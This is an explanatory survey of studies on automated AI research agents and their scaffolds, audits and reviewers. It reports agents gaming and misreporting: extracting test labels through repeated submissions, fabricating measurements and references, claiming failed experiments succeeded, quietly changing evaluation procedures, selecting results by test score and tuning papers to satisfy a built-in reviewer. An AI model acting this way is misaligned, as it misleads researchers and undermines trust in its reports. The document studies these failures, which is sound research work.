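An agent can change one prediction, resubmit, and check the score. If the score rises, the new prediction is correct, and if it falls, the old one was, so each extra submission reveals one label. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the agents' tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the task. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

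The usual protection is a held-out test, which uses data that the search did not. If the agent has extracted labels or chosen lucky seeds, its advantage should disappear on new examples. But other tricks can work on the held-out data too. Wen and colleagues included harder problems in their tests, and some of the tricks still worked. If the most common answer tends to be right for ordinary mathematics problems, it may also tend to be right for competition problems. A dataset with only one proposed answer per problem would expose this trick, because no answer would be more common than another.

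Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets, as they did when they tried the chat methods on mathematics and programming. Those tests are the main evidence that the best method was a real improvement. The 0.97 result is weaker evidence, because the agents had received so many scores on the test data that the data had in effect become part of their search.

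Prime Intellect built its protections into the rules. In earlier runs, agents had exploited the freedom to choose how many repeats to include in the statistical test, so the August test fixed the number at eight. After hundreds of monitoring reports, Prime Intellect had found no cheating. The fixed test still has a small weakness if an agent can take it repeatedly. An agent that submitted 100 methods, none with a true average better than 3.28, would have a chance of about

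$$1-0.999^{100} \approx 10\%$$

of getting at least one accepted. Training the accepted method again with new seeds would usually reveal the mistake.

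## General coding agents in place of fixed pipelines, 2025–2026

Autoresearch needed only three files because it relied on a coding agent to write, run and debug the code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read and write files, run commands and respond to the output. Earlier scaffolds, such as the first AI Scientist and AIDE, split writing, running and debugging code into separate steps. A coding agent does all of this in one loop and decides when to go back a step. It can also open the script and the logs while it writes the paper, which a writing module given only a results table cannot do.

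From 2025, researchers replaced more and more of their own modules with general coding agents. This raised the question of how much of the scaffold was still necessary.

### Six agents and a shared folder

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to get from an idea to a finished paper with as little scaffolding as possible. They gave six jobs to instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

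1. Combine two published papers into a research idea.
2. Turn the idea into testable hypotheses, with datasets, baselines and measurements.
3. Write step-by-step instructions for the experiments.
4. Check whether the results really test the hypotheses and whether the statistics are sound.
5. After a failure, decide whether to revise the hypotheses, revise the idea or ask another model for advice.
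6. Outline the paper.

Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments, and later turned the outline into a paper. The agents passed work on as plain files in a project folder. Each agent received a list of the files and chose which to open. Its tools only let it read, write and list files, and have another model search the web.

The agents started from more than 135 papers and proposed ideas, which other model instances reviewed. People then chose four to try, after asking the source papers' authors for their opinions on most of them.

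| Idea | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Players of the card game Hanabi learn to read a new partner's signals | The model wrote a simplified prototype and kept reinstalling an outdated version of the game | Failed during coding |
| A program plans by tree search inside a learned model of an unpredictable world | Training got through less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code switched to a simpler method. Both that method and the baseline then played the test game almost perfectly | Failed at evaluation |
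| A learned model of the world reproduces what a vision model perceives instead of raw pixels | The plan used fixed recordings, but the baseline has to learn by acting. The rebuilt baseline received no real rewards and scored 95% below its published level | Failed at evaluation |
| Inconsistent answers reveal jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training | The detector did not work, so the revision agent changed the question to why it failed | Published |

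The published project used a measure called semantic entropy. The scaffold asks a model the same thing several times and groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

If a model answers a jailbreak five times, with two refusals, two answers that comply and one that hedges, the entropy is about 1.5, while five refusals would give 0. The detector was meant to catch jailbreaks by their high entropy, but it missed 85% to 98% of them, and simpler measures of how much the answers varied did better. Models with strong safety training tend to refuse in nearly the same words every time, so their answers look as consistent as answers to a harmless question.

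The paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. Two of the three AI reviewers and the human reviewer rated it a borderline accept. Trehan and Chopra had picked this idea because it seemed feasible. It needed data analysis instead of a complicated learning system, and its negative result was still worth reporting.

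Many of the failures came from the coding agent's habits. It preferred libraries that were common in its training data, even when its instructions named another. After switching to the specified library, it would wrongly attribute unrelated errors to it and switch back. When code was slow or difficult, the agent often replaced the proposed method with an easier one. In the tree-search project, the evaluation agent pointed out that, after such a change, the method's name no longer described the algorithm.

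In other cases the agents reported success when an experiment had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluation agent, which relied on Claude Code's own progress reports instead of the raw logs. The agents also lacked judgment about experiments. They tested the tree-search idea with a single random seed, and they compared methods even though the baseline was obviously broken.

Trehan and Chopra responded by adding a file of settings, a log of every session and a separate check of the code before each run. They didn't measure how much any of these helped, and one or two runs per idea are too few to show how common each failure is. People stopped most of the failed projects, noticed meaningless outputs that the agents had missed and edited the paper twice, partly to tone down its claims.

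### One model, two scaffolds

CORE-Bench tests a narrower part of research, reproducing published results. In its hardest version, an agent receives the code from a paper in computer science, social science or medicine. It must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The benchmark's developers had built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that they could compare models on equal terms. In late 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same tasks with Claude Code instead. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the developers' announcement, gives the scores:

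| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score, and its cost fell from $169 to $87, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks. The four-task difference for Opus 4.1 could easily be chance, but the difference for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks.

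The developers then checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand. They found eight tasks where the grading program had rejected a correct answer, and they dropped a ninth because its data were no longer online. This raised the score to 95%. Few of these errors had mattered when the best agents solved a fifth of the tasks, because weak agents seldom reached a valid answer that the grading program didn't allow for.

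The developers suggested two explanations for the gap between scaffolds. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The detailed instructions are unlikely to be the whole reason, because a general-purpose scaffold from the same team scored even lower with this model, at 33%, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

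METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such gap with the same model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR normally measures this with two general scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one instance of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the winning action.

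METR compared the scaffolds by repeatedly resampling its data. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with barely changed its result.

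This is evidence against a claim in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that much of the recent gain in practical ability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. The claim could still be right about everyday use, because people normally use these tools interactively and METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply.

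Together, the two tests are stronger evidence that CORE-Agent was a poor match for Opus 4.5 than that Claude Code was exceptionally good. A bad scaffold can make a strong model do much worse, but two sensible scaffolds may perform about equally well.

### ResearchArena

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave complete research projects to three coding agents: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision, for a total of 117 papers.

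The ResearchArena scaffold gave the agent a field and short guidelines for choosing an idea, running experiments and writing the paper. The guidelines specified which files to produce, but the agent decided how to do the research. After each stage, the agent scored its own work and could revise it up to three times.

The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or $9 each. FARS, a closed system from the company Analemma, has separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing, which share a workspace. It reportedly cost $104,000 to produce more than 100 papers, or about $1,040 per paper by Zhang and colleagues' estimate.

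The first test used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that reads only the paper and scores it from 0 to 10 on ICLR's scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, compared with 5.06 for FARS. Zhang and colleagues also had the reviewer score 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR. These averaged 5.42 when weighted by the conference's acceptance rate, so Claude Code appeared to match the average human submission.

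But the reviewer barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. It gave the papers that ICLR had accepted an average of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, while human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02. Its written recommendations were also much less favourable to the agents than its scores. Zhang and colleagues read all the reviews and classed each as an acceptance or a rejection. On that basis, the reviewer would have accepted 52% of the human papers that ICLR rejected, 41% of Claude Code's papers, 22% of FARS's, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's.

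In the second test, all three coding agents reviewed every paper, with access to its code and logs. Two of the researchers also inspected each paper and its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or methods that did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
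| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Average number of experiments planned | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

The percentages are shares of each agent's 39 papers. "False references" includes both invented papers and real papers cited with wrong details. An experiment counted as underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset or a single random seed when the claim needed several.

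The fall in scores is weaker evidence than the fault rates, because the second test changed both the reviewers and what they could see. Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7, a much larger gap than the fall. The table also includes no human papers for comparison, and their code might contain faults too.

The files for one of Kimi Code's papers show that the agent typed target results into the program, which then produced "measurements" by picking random numbers near them. Claude Code claimed to have tested compilers on 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. Codex made few such false claims, partly because it attempted less. It described many of its papers as pilot studies, and one paper tested its idea on only one image model and one dataset.

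ResearchArena's guidelines required agents to cite only real papers and to make every number match the results files, but these instructions alone were not enough. The guidelines may also have contributed to some of the weak experiments, because they repeatedly called for "a fixed random seed", which an agent could easily take to mean one run.

Better hardware did not raise scores either. When Codex repeated the eight fields that needed graphics processors on more powerful machines, its average score with code and logs fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Only Codex was tested this way, and it planned so few experiments that it may not have needed the extra power.

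Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue, though some had worthwhile ideas. One paper, by Claude Code, found that programs for inferring cause and effect can detect some violations of their assumptions much better than others, but its experiments were too weak and disorganised to be convincing.

### Do better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

A case for doing without scaffolds could go like this:

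1. Researchers built scaffolds to make up for models' weaknesses, such as short context windows and poor planning.
2. Newer models have lost most of these weaknesses.
3. Fixed steps stop a strong model from choosing a better approach.
4. Scaffolds do nothing else that matters.
5. Therefore, a strong model needs only a simple loop with access to files and commands.

The early history mostly supports the claim that scaffolds exist to make up for models' limitations. Ought split up questions because a paper would not fit into the model's context, and Coscientist's tools supplied facts that GPT-4 lacked. But the AIRA2 scaffold kept its test data hidden to make scores comparable, which matters however good the model is.

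ResearchArena supports the claim that models no longer need much of their scaffolding. An ordinary coding agent with a few pages of guidelines wrote papers that scored at least as well as those from FARS, at about a hundredth of the price. The two systems used different models and covered different topics, so the comparison is rough.

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) compared four coding harnesses on five research tasks, such as predicting video frames and tuning settings. Codex and Claude Code each ran with four models, while Pi and OpenCode, which work with models from several companies, each ran with three. Each of the 70 resulting projects ended in a paper that an automated reviewer scored.

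Changing the harness but keeping the same model made only a small difference, less than changing the model did. No harness was best with every model, and OpenCode came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Models did not consistently do better with their own company's harness, which is evidence against tuning as a general explanation for results like CORE-Bench's.

However, all four harnesses ran inside The Agentic Scientist, a large scaffold from Sakana AI that sets the stages, shares findings between agents and checks their work. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of coding agent matters little within such a scaffold, but not whether it would matter without one. The reviewer also saw only the papers, so it could have missed the faults that ResearchArena's inspectors found in the files.

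CORE-Bench is the best evidence that the wrong scaffold can limit a strong model's performance. This is a reason to avoid unsuitable steps, but not to avoid fixed steps altogether. Robin, for example, lost little by switching to a fixed order of steps.

The claim that scaffolds do nothing else is the weakest part of the argument. ResearchArena's agents could open their own results files, were told to report them accurately and had several chances to revise, but many still reported numbers that did not match the files. A program outside the agent could have checked at least some of those numbers automatically. An experiment in which agents rewrote a scaffold is more direct evidence against the claim.

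### AIDE²: agents that improve a scaffold

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², from the company that made AIDE. It has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent edits code for a task, such as training a model, until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's own code and rewrites it. The scaffold then grades the new version $a$ on $T$ tasks:

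$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\hat{x}_t),$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the solution that the agent submits for task $t$ and $r_t$ scores it on data that the agent has not seen. If the grade is the highest so far, the new version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

The inner agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash with the same budget, so any gain could not come from a better model or more spending. The outer agent was Weco AI's production system, which people had developed over two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites, and the scaffold accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production system.

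The best of many noisy grades is partly luck, so four tests that had played no part in the selection are better evidence:

| Test | Starting agent | Final agent | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: optimisation problems from programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench: average percentile in Kaggle competitions | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-bench: average improvement on research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
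| WeatherBench 2: gain in forecasting skill | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly outperformed the starting one in the first three tests. It was well ahead of the production system on ALE-Bench, but their results on MLE-bench and FML-bench were too close to show which was better. The weather test had one task and three runs per agent, and the results of the starting agent and production system varied greatly between runs.

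The starting agent always built on its best program and put the history of all its attempts into most prompts. The final agent chooses between five styles of solution, such as cautious changes or a complete rewrite, using a rule that favors styles that have scored well but also gives rarely tried ones a chance. Every five steps, it also tries a different style on the best program so far. Its prompts contain a short summary of recent attempts, plus common error messages if at least 15% of programs have crashed. This made the typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the test.

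Some of the changes did not improve the search method. One new rule for avoiding lucky scores never affected which program the agent submitted. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case if one failed, so part of the rise in the grade may have come from the repair. The repair was harmless, but an agent that can change how its own work is scored could also cheat.

The new scaffold did not increase cheating on one separate test. In 38 cases, agents wrote faster code for graphics processors, and the researchers checked whether the speed-up persisted in real training. The share of cases where the speed-up mostly vanished or the code crashed fell from 55% to 32%, although the outer loop had not selected for this.

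Srikanth and colleagues also tried the two scaffolds with stronger models. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the final scaffold scored 1,858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the starting scaffold scored 1,796, so improving the scaffold raised the score more than using the stronger model did. On MLE-bench, Fable 5 scored about the same with either scaffold. Some of the ALE-Bench gain probably came from fixing the starting agent's long prompts, which had caused 48 runs to end early. A scaffold without this problem might have gained less.

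If improved agents were also better at improving agents, progress could speed up. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production system. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The runs varied too much to show which was better, and settling the question would have required many more runs, which Srikanth and colleagues considered too expensive.

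## Building checks into the scaffold, 2025–2026

ResearchArena's guidelines required agents to report only numbers that matched their files, but many of the papers broke that rule. Several groups have tried building the checks into the scaffold instead. Comparing numbers with files is the easy part, but a paper can report every number correctly and still mislead, for example if the system tried ten methods and described only the one that happened to do best.

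### Faults that leave no trace in the paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second AI Scientist for four such faults. They invented a new research problem so that neither system could draw on remembered solutions. The systems had to develop a method for predicting whether a row of coloured shapes is labelled "accept" or "reject". A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determines the label.

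**Choosing easy datasets.** Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names and asked each system to pick four. They also listed the best known accuracy for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The second AI Scientist picked 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when it didn't see the accuracies. Agent Laboratory didn't favor easy datasets, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list.

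**Using test data in training.** The researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. If 30% are wrong, even a perfect method matches only about 70% of the labels, so a much higher score is suspicious. The second AI Scientist scored over 97% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers did not always mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory made similar replacements in two runs and disclosed neither.

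**Reporting the more flattering measure.** The systems could use two measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Wrong labels in the test data lowered one measure more than the other, but neither system favoured the higher one. Agent Laboratory used only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the task description listed it first. In a different kind of failure, the second AI Scientist used neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted others.

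**Selecting results by test score.** Both scaffolds show a model the results of several attempts and let it choose the best. Luo and colleagues collected sets of five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. The choice should have stayed the same, because researchers are supposed to use test data only for a final measurement.

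| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is the clearest of the four results. When a system selects by test score, the score it reports is partly due to luck, and its paper usually presents that score as an ordinary test result.

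Luo and colleagues then had a Gemini model look for the faults in finished projects. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Some faults were rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For a leak, for example, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data and edited the logs to match.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from paper, logs and code |
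|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Results selected by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than guessing. This may be partly because the researchers planted the faults by editing code, which need not change anything in the paper. But a real leak may not show in the paper either. Even with the logs and code, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a particular fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings about it would be right.

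Newer auditors, which have better records to work from, do much better. Queen and colleagues planted errors in the work of DiscoveryAgent, which saves a checkpoint of every action. Their audit agent scored 96.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many errors it found with how many of its reports were correct. People who could question the audit agent reported planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. A long run can produce tens of thousands of lines of code, so releasing the files helps little if nobody can read them all.

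### Different answers from the same data

This kind of audit compares a study with its own files, so it cannot reveal that another reasonable analysis would have given the opposite answer.

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent worked alone on six questions, including whether daily trading volume had changed, and wrote a report. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars concluded that it had grown by about 6% a year, while the 60 that measured it in shares concluded that it had shrunk by nearly 5% a year. Both answers can be right, because the fund's share price rose over the period.

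The agents agreed much more when the question specified the measure. All 150 found that the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had narrowed, typically by a little over 6% a year. On vaguer questions, agents running different models tended to choose different measures. To measure how efficient the market was, all 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 chose one statistic, while 87 of the 100 running Sonnet 4.6 chose another.

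Gao and Xiao then had two reviewing agents comment on each report. The agents that wrote the reports revised them, but the spread of the estimates hardly changed. In a further round, every agent received the five highest-rated reports. Among agents using the same measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99% on the questions where they converged. Much of this was imitation, as 62 of the 87 Sonnet agents replaced their statistic with the one in the top reports. The overall spread grew on two questions because the top reports introduced new options that only some agents adopted.

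In an earlier experiment that Gao and Xiao based theirs on, 164 human research teams also got widely varying results from the same data, and several rounds of feedback reduced the spread by 47%. But repeating an analysis is much cheaper with agents. The median first analysis cost $3.17, so a scaffold could run ten and report where the results differ. That would be more informative than showing the ten agents the same examples to get them to agree.

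### A hypothesis with its own checks

In the first AI Scientist's paper on adaptive denoising, the code for "upscaling" did nothing useful, and no part of the scaffold compared the code with the idea. Sakana AI's third system, The Agentic Scientist, makes this comparison in every experiment.

A task consists of a starting program, an evaluator that scores programs during the search and, optionally, a separate evaluator used at the end of the search. A person supplies the task, or agents draft it from a short description. When agents draft it, the scaffold checks that the two evaluators use different data. Drafting by agents works for simple tasks but is still unreliable for larger ones.

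Several workers then search in parallel. In each cycle, a worker runs two agents. The ideation agent reads the results so far but may not run experiments or change any program. It writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan, and a list of checks called rubrics. The scaffold rejects the proposal if any part is missing. The execution agent then writes and tests programs within a fixed budget and collects evidence for each check.

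The scaffold makes two separate decisions about the result. It marks the proposal as complete only if an attempt passes every check. It replaces the worker's best program only if the new one runs correctly and scores higher. Suppose the student's hypothesis is that skipping the worst fifth of each batch raises accuracy, and one of the checks is that training really does skip a fifth:

| What the program does | Checks | Accuracy | Result |
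|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the worst fifth | Pass | Rises | Proposal complete; new best program |
| Skips the worst fifth | Pass | Falls | Proposal complete, with a negative result; old program stays |
| Skips nothing but trains a larger network | Fail | Rises | Proposal incomplete; new best program |

In the last row, a scaffold that uses only the score would wrongly credit the skipping rule with a gain that came from a larger network. The Agentic Scientist can still keep the better program, but the record shows that nobody has tested the hypothesis.

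After the search, an agent compares the best program with the starting one and proposes baselines and ablations. Another agent discards proposals that are irrelevant, impractical or change more than one thing. The scaffold runs the rest, using several random seeds if necessary. In a project on classifying table rows, an ablation showed that a new training loss the system had introduced made no measurable difference. Other changes raised balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, from 0.606 to 0.778. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 0.781 to 0.766, which the search score alone would not have shown.

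The agent that writes the paper must also link each claim to the file that supports it, and a program checks the links. In every round of revision, an audit agent with a read-only copy of the files looks for numbers that don't match and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. The writing agent must then fix these problems.

### A missing check

Lange and colleagues ran ablations of the system on one of the problems from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. The task was to teach a small language model to solve math questions. The best program raised the model's accuracy on test questions from 47.8% to 68.0%, mostly by combining known techniques.

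With two workers, the system matched one worker's best score in less than half the time. Four workers did no better than two, perhaps because they all pursued similar small improvements. Letting two workers share their conclusions sped up the search and helped the weaker one catch up, but the difference in the final best score was not statistically significant. Each configuration had only three runs.

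These ablations test only the search, so they don't measure the contribution of the rubrics, the map of claims or the audit agent, which are the main difference from a plain coding agent. Lange and colleagues did measure the effect of one kind of check, the inspections in the module that draws diagrams. Without them, the diagrams' score for faithfulness to the method fell from 32.0 to 25.2, where 50 would equal diagrams drawn by people.

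The same experiments exposed a gap in the rubrics. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed the evaluation procedure. The original took one answer from the trained model for each question, while the agent's version took several and used the most common, which raises accuracy without improving the training. The instructions asked for better training but did not explicitly require a fixed evaluation, and none of the rubrics covered changes to it. The evaluator accepted the programs, and people discovered the change only when they inspected the code.

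The agent may not have been trying to cheat, since the instructions didn't rule out what it did. But the case shows why a list of checks is weaker than a test procedure that agents cannot edit. A developer can add a rubric for each new trick, but usually only after someone has noticed it. Wen and colleagues also failed to predict the tricks their weak-to-strong researchers used.

### The paper at ALIFE 2026

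The Agentic Scientist's only paper to go through outside review had a good deal of human help. The paper, at the artificial-life conference ALIFE, is about error diffusion, a way to train neural networks without backpropagation. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards through a network to calculate how each weight affected the error. People chose the subject, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. One rubric prohibited hidden forms of backpropagation, which would have scored well but defeated the purpose.

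A development version of the system extended error diffusion from two classes to many. The extended method reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. People then moved the best version of the method to simulated control tasks, where the system adapted it further.

Before submission, people added 664 words to the system's draft and deleted 405 (17.5% and 10.7% of its length). They checked that the code matched the hypotheses, added statistical tests and verified every reference. Some citations did not support the claims attached to them. The draft also omitted the original work on error diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page.

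The most important correction was to the draft's claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the same learning algorithm with backpropagation on some control tasks. People changed this to "performs on par with". The edit affected a tiny share of the text, but it removed the claimed advantage over the standard method. The researchers used a development version of the system, so it is unclear whether the finished version's audit agent would have caught the mistake.

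The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk. For the final version, people added another 1,329 words (32.8% of the submission's length) and deleted 630 (15.6%). They added new results, weakened several claims about earlier work, and replaced "gradient" with terms such as "proxy gradient" because the method doesn't calculate true gradients. The finished paper is therefore good evidence that the system can do useful work for researchers, but weak evidence of what the system could publish alone.

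### When the checker is also the target

ScientistTwo, from Google Cloud, has even more checking stages, and language models make most of the decisions. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it problems from 107 papers at leading machine-learning conferences, aiming to beat each paper's results. The system lists weaknesses of the published method, proposes remedies and ranks them by novelty. It tries the top ideas on part of the benchmark before running the promising ones in full. At most stages, a critic agent accepts the work, rejects it or sends it back. The system then runs ablations and removes parts of the method that don't help.

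ScientistTwo beat the published results on 86 of the 107 problems. The median gain was 7.7% and the average 25.2%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. The system chooses its best idea using results on the full benchmark and reports results on the same benchmark, so some of the gain probably comes from choosing ideas that scored well by chance, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

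Nam and colleagues go further and present the papers as better than human ones on average. This claim rests on automated reviewers. One of them, ScholarPeer, is part of the scaffold. If it gives a draft less than 8 out of 10, agents run extra experiments to answer its criticisms and revise the text. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer plays no part in this process, so it is a useful comparison. These are the scores for 49 of the papers:

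| Rounds of review | ScholarPeer: score | ScholarPeer: accepted | Stanford reviewer: score | Stanford reviewer: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The first round may have improved the papers, since both reviewers' scores rose. The second raised only ScholarPeer's score. By then the system was probably learning to satisfy that reviewer, much as Agent Laboratory's drafts had come to suit the reviewer that selected their edits.

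The Stanford reviewer gave ScientistTwo's papers slightly higher average scores than the human papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, but a lower average than the selected "spotlight" papers from ICML (5.7 compared with 6.1). All 107 human papers together averaged about 5.8, compared with 5.7 for ScientistTwo, whose average leaves out the 21 problems on which it failed. Differences this small mean little because the reviewer barely separated accepted from rejected papers in ResearchArena's test.

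Adding a second AI reviewer is less of a safeguard than adding a second human reviewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. AI reviewers are still worth having alongside human reviewers, because most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct.

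ScientistTwo's audit of its files is more convincing than its review scores. Before repairs, the method described in 11 of 50 papers did not match the code, and 19 of 1,840 references were false. After agents looked for such faults and repaired them, the audit found none in the 49 remaining papers. Rerunning the code also reproduced all the reported scores. The repair agents and the audit looked for the same kinds of fault, so other kinds may remain. Still, describing the wrong method in one paper in five is a serious problem, and a scaffold can apparently fix it.

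### 936 agents and a shared server

A much larger experiment let agents publish, check one another's work and develop their own rules. Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors released the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* on the research website alphaXiv on 19 November 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the set-up and results in detail.

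For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server, as agents had done on a small scale in *AgentRxiv*. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on language models small enough for others to rerun, and sent about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

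The ledger worked as intended. Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in all. Negative results were also common, with only 22.6% of the studies reporting support for their main hypothesis.

But a number can match its file even if the experiment was wrong. In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal, whose agents wrote reviews for less than four cents each. During an outage, the editor agent read the code of three waiting submissions instead of sending them to referees, and within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answers, one prompt supplied the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the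 editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Referees who read only the text were much less useful. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation. Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Tests of major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of minor ones did so in 24 of 120. Written criticisms were therefore worth testing, but too unreliable to judge a paper by on their own.

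Agents often misread results even when the numbers were sound. In 68% of 552 abstracts reporting null results, they treated the lack of a significant difference as proof that there was no effect. This is a basic statistical error, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents also mistook technical failures for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Kosmos had similarly analyzed data accurately but interpreted the results much less accurately.

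The researchers compared 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored each paper out of 10 without information about who had written it. The agents' papers scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence, and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. However, the Gemini models read only text, and all 21 text-only judges in another part of the study failed a basic test with scrambled text.

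A comparison within continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones, found a much larger shortage of new ideas.

| Share of papers that... | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
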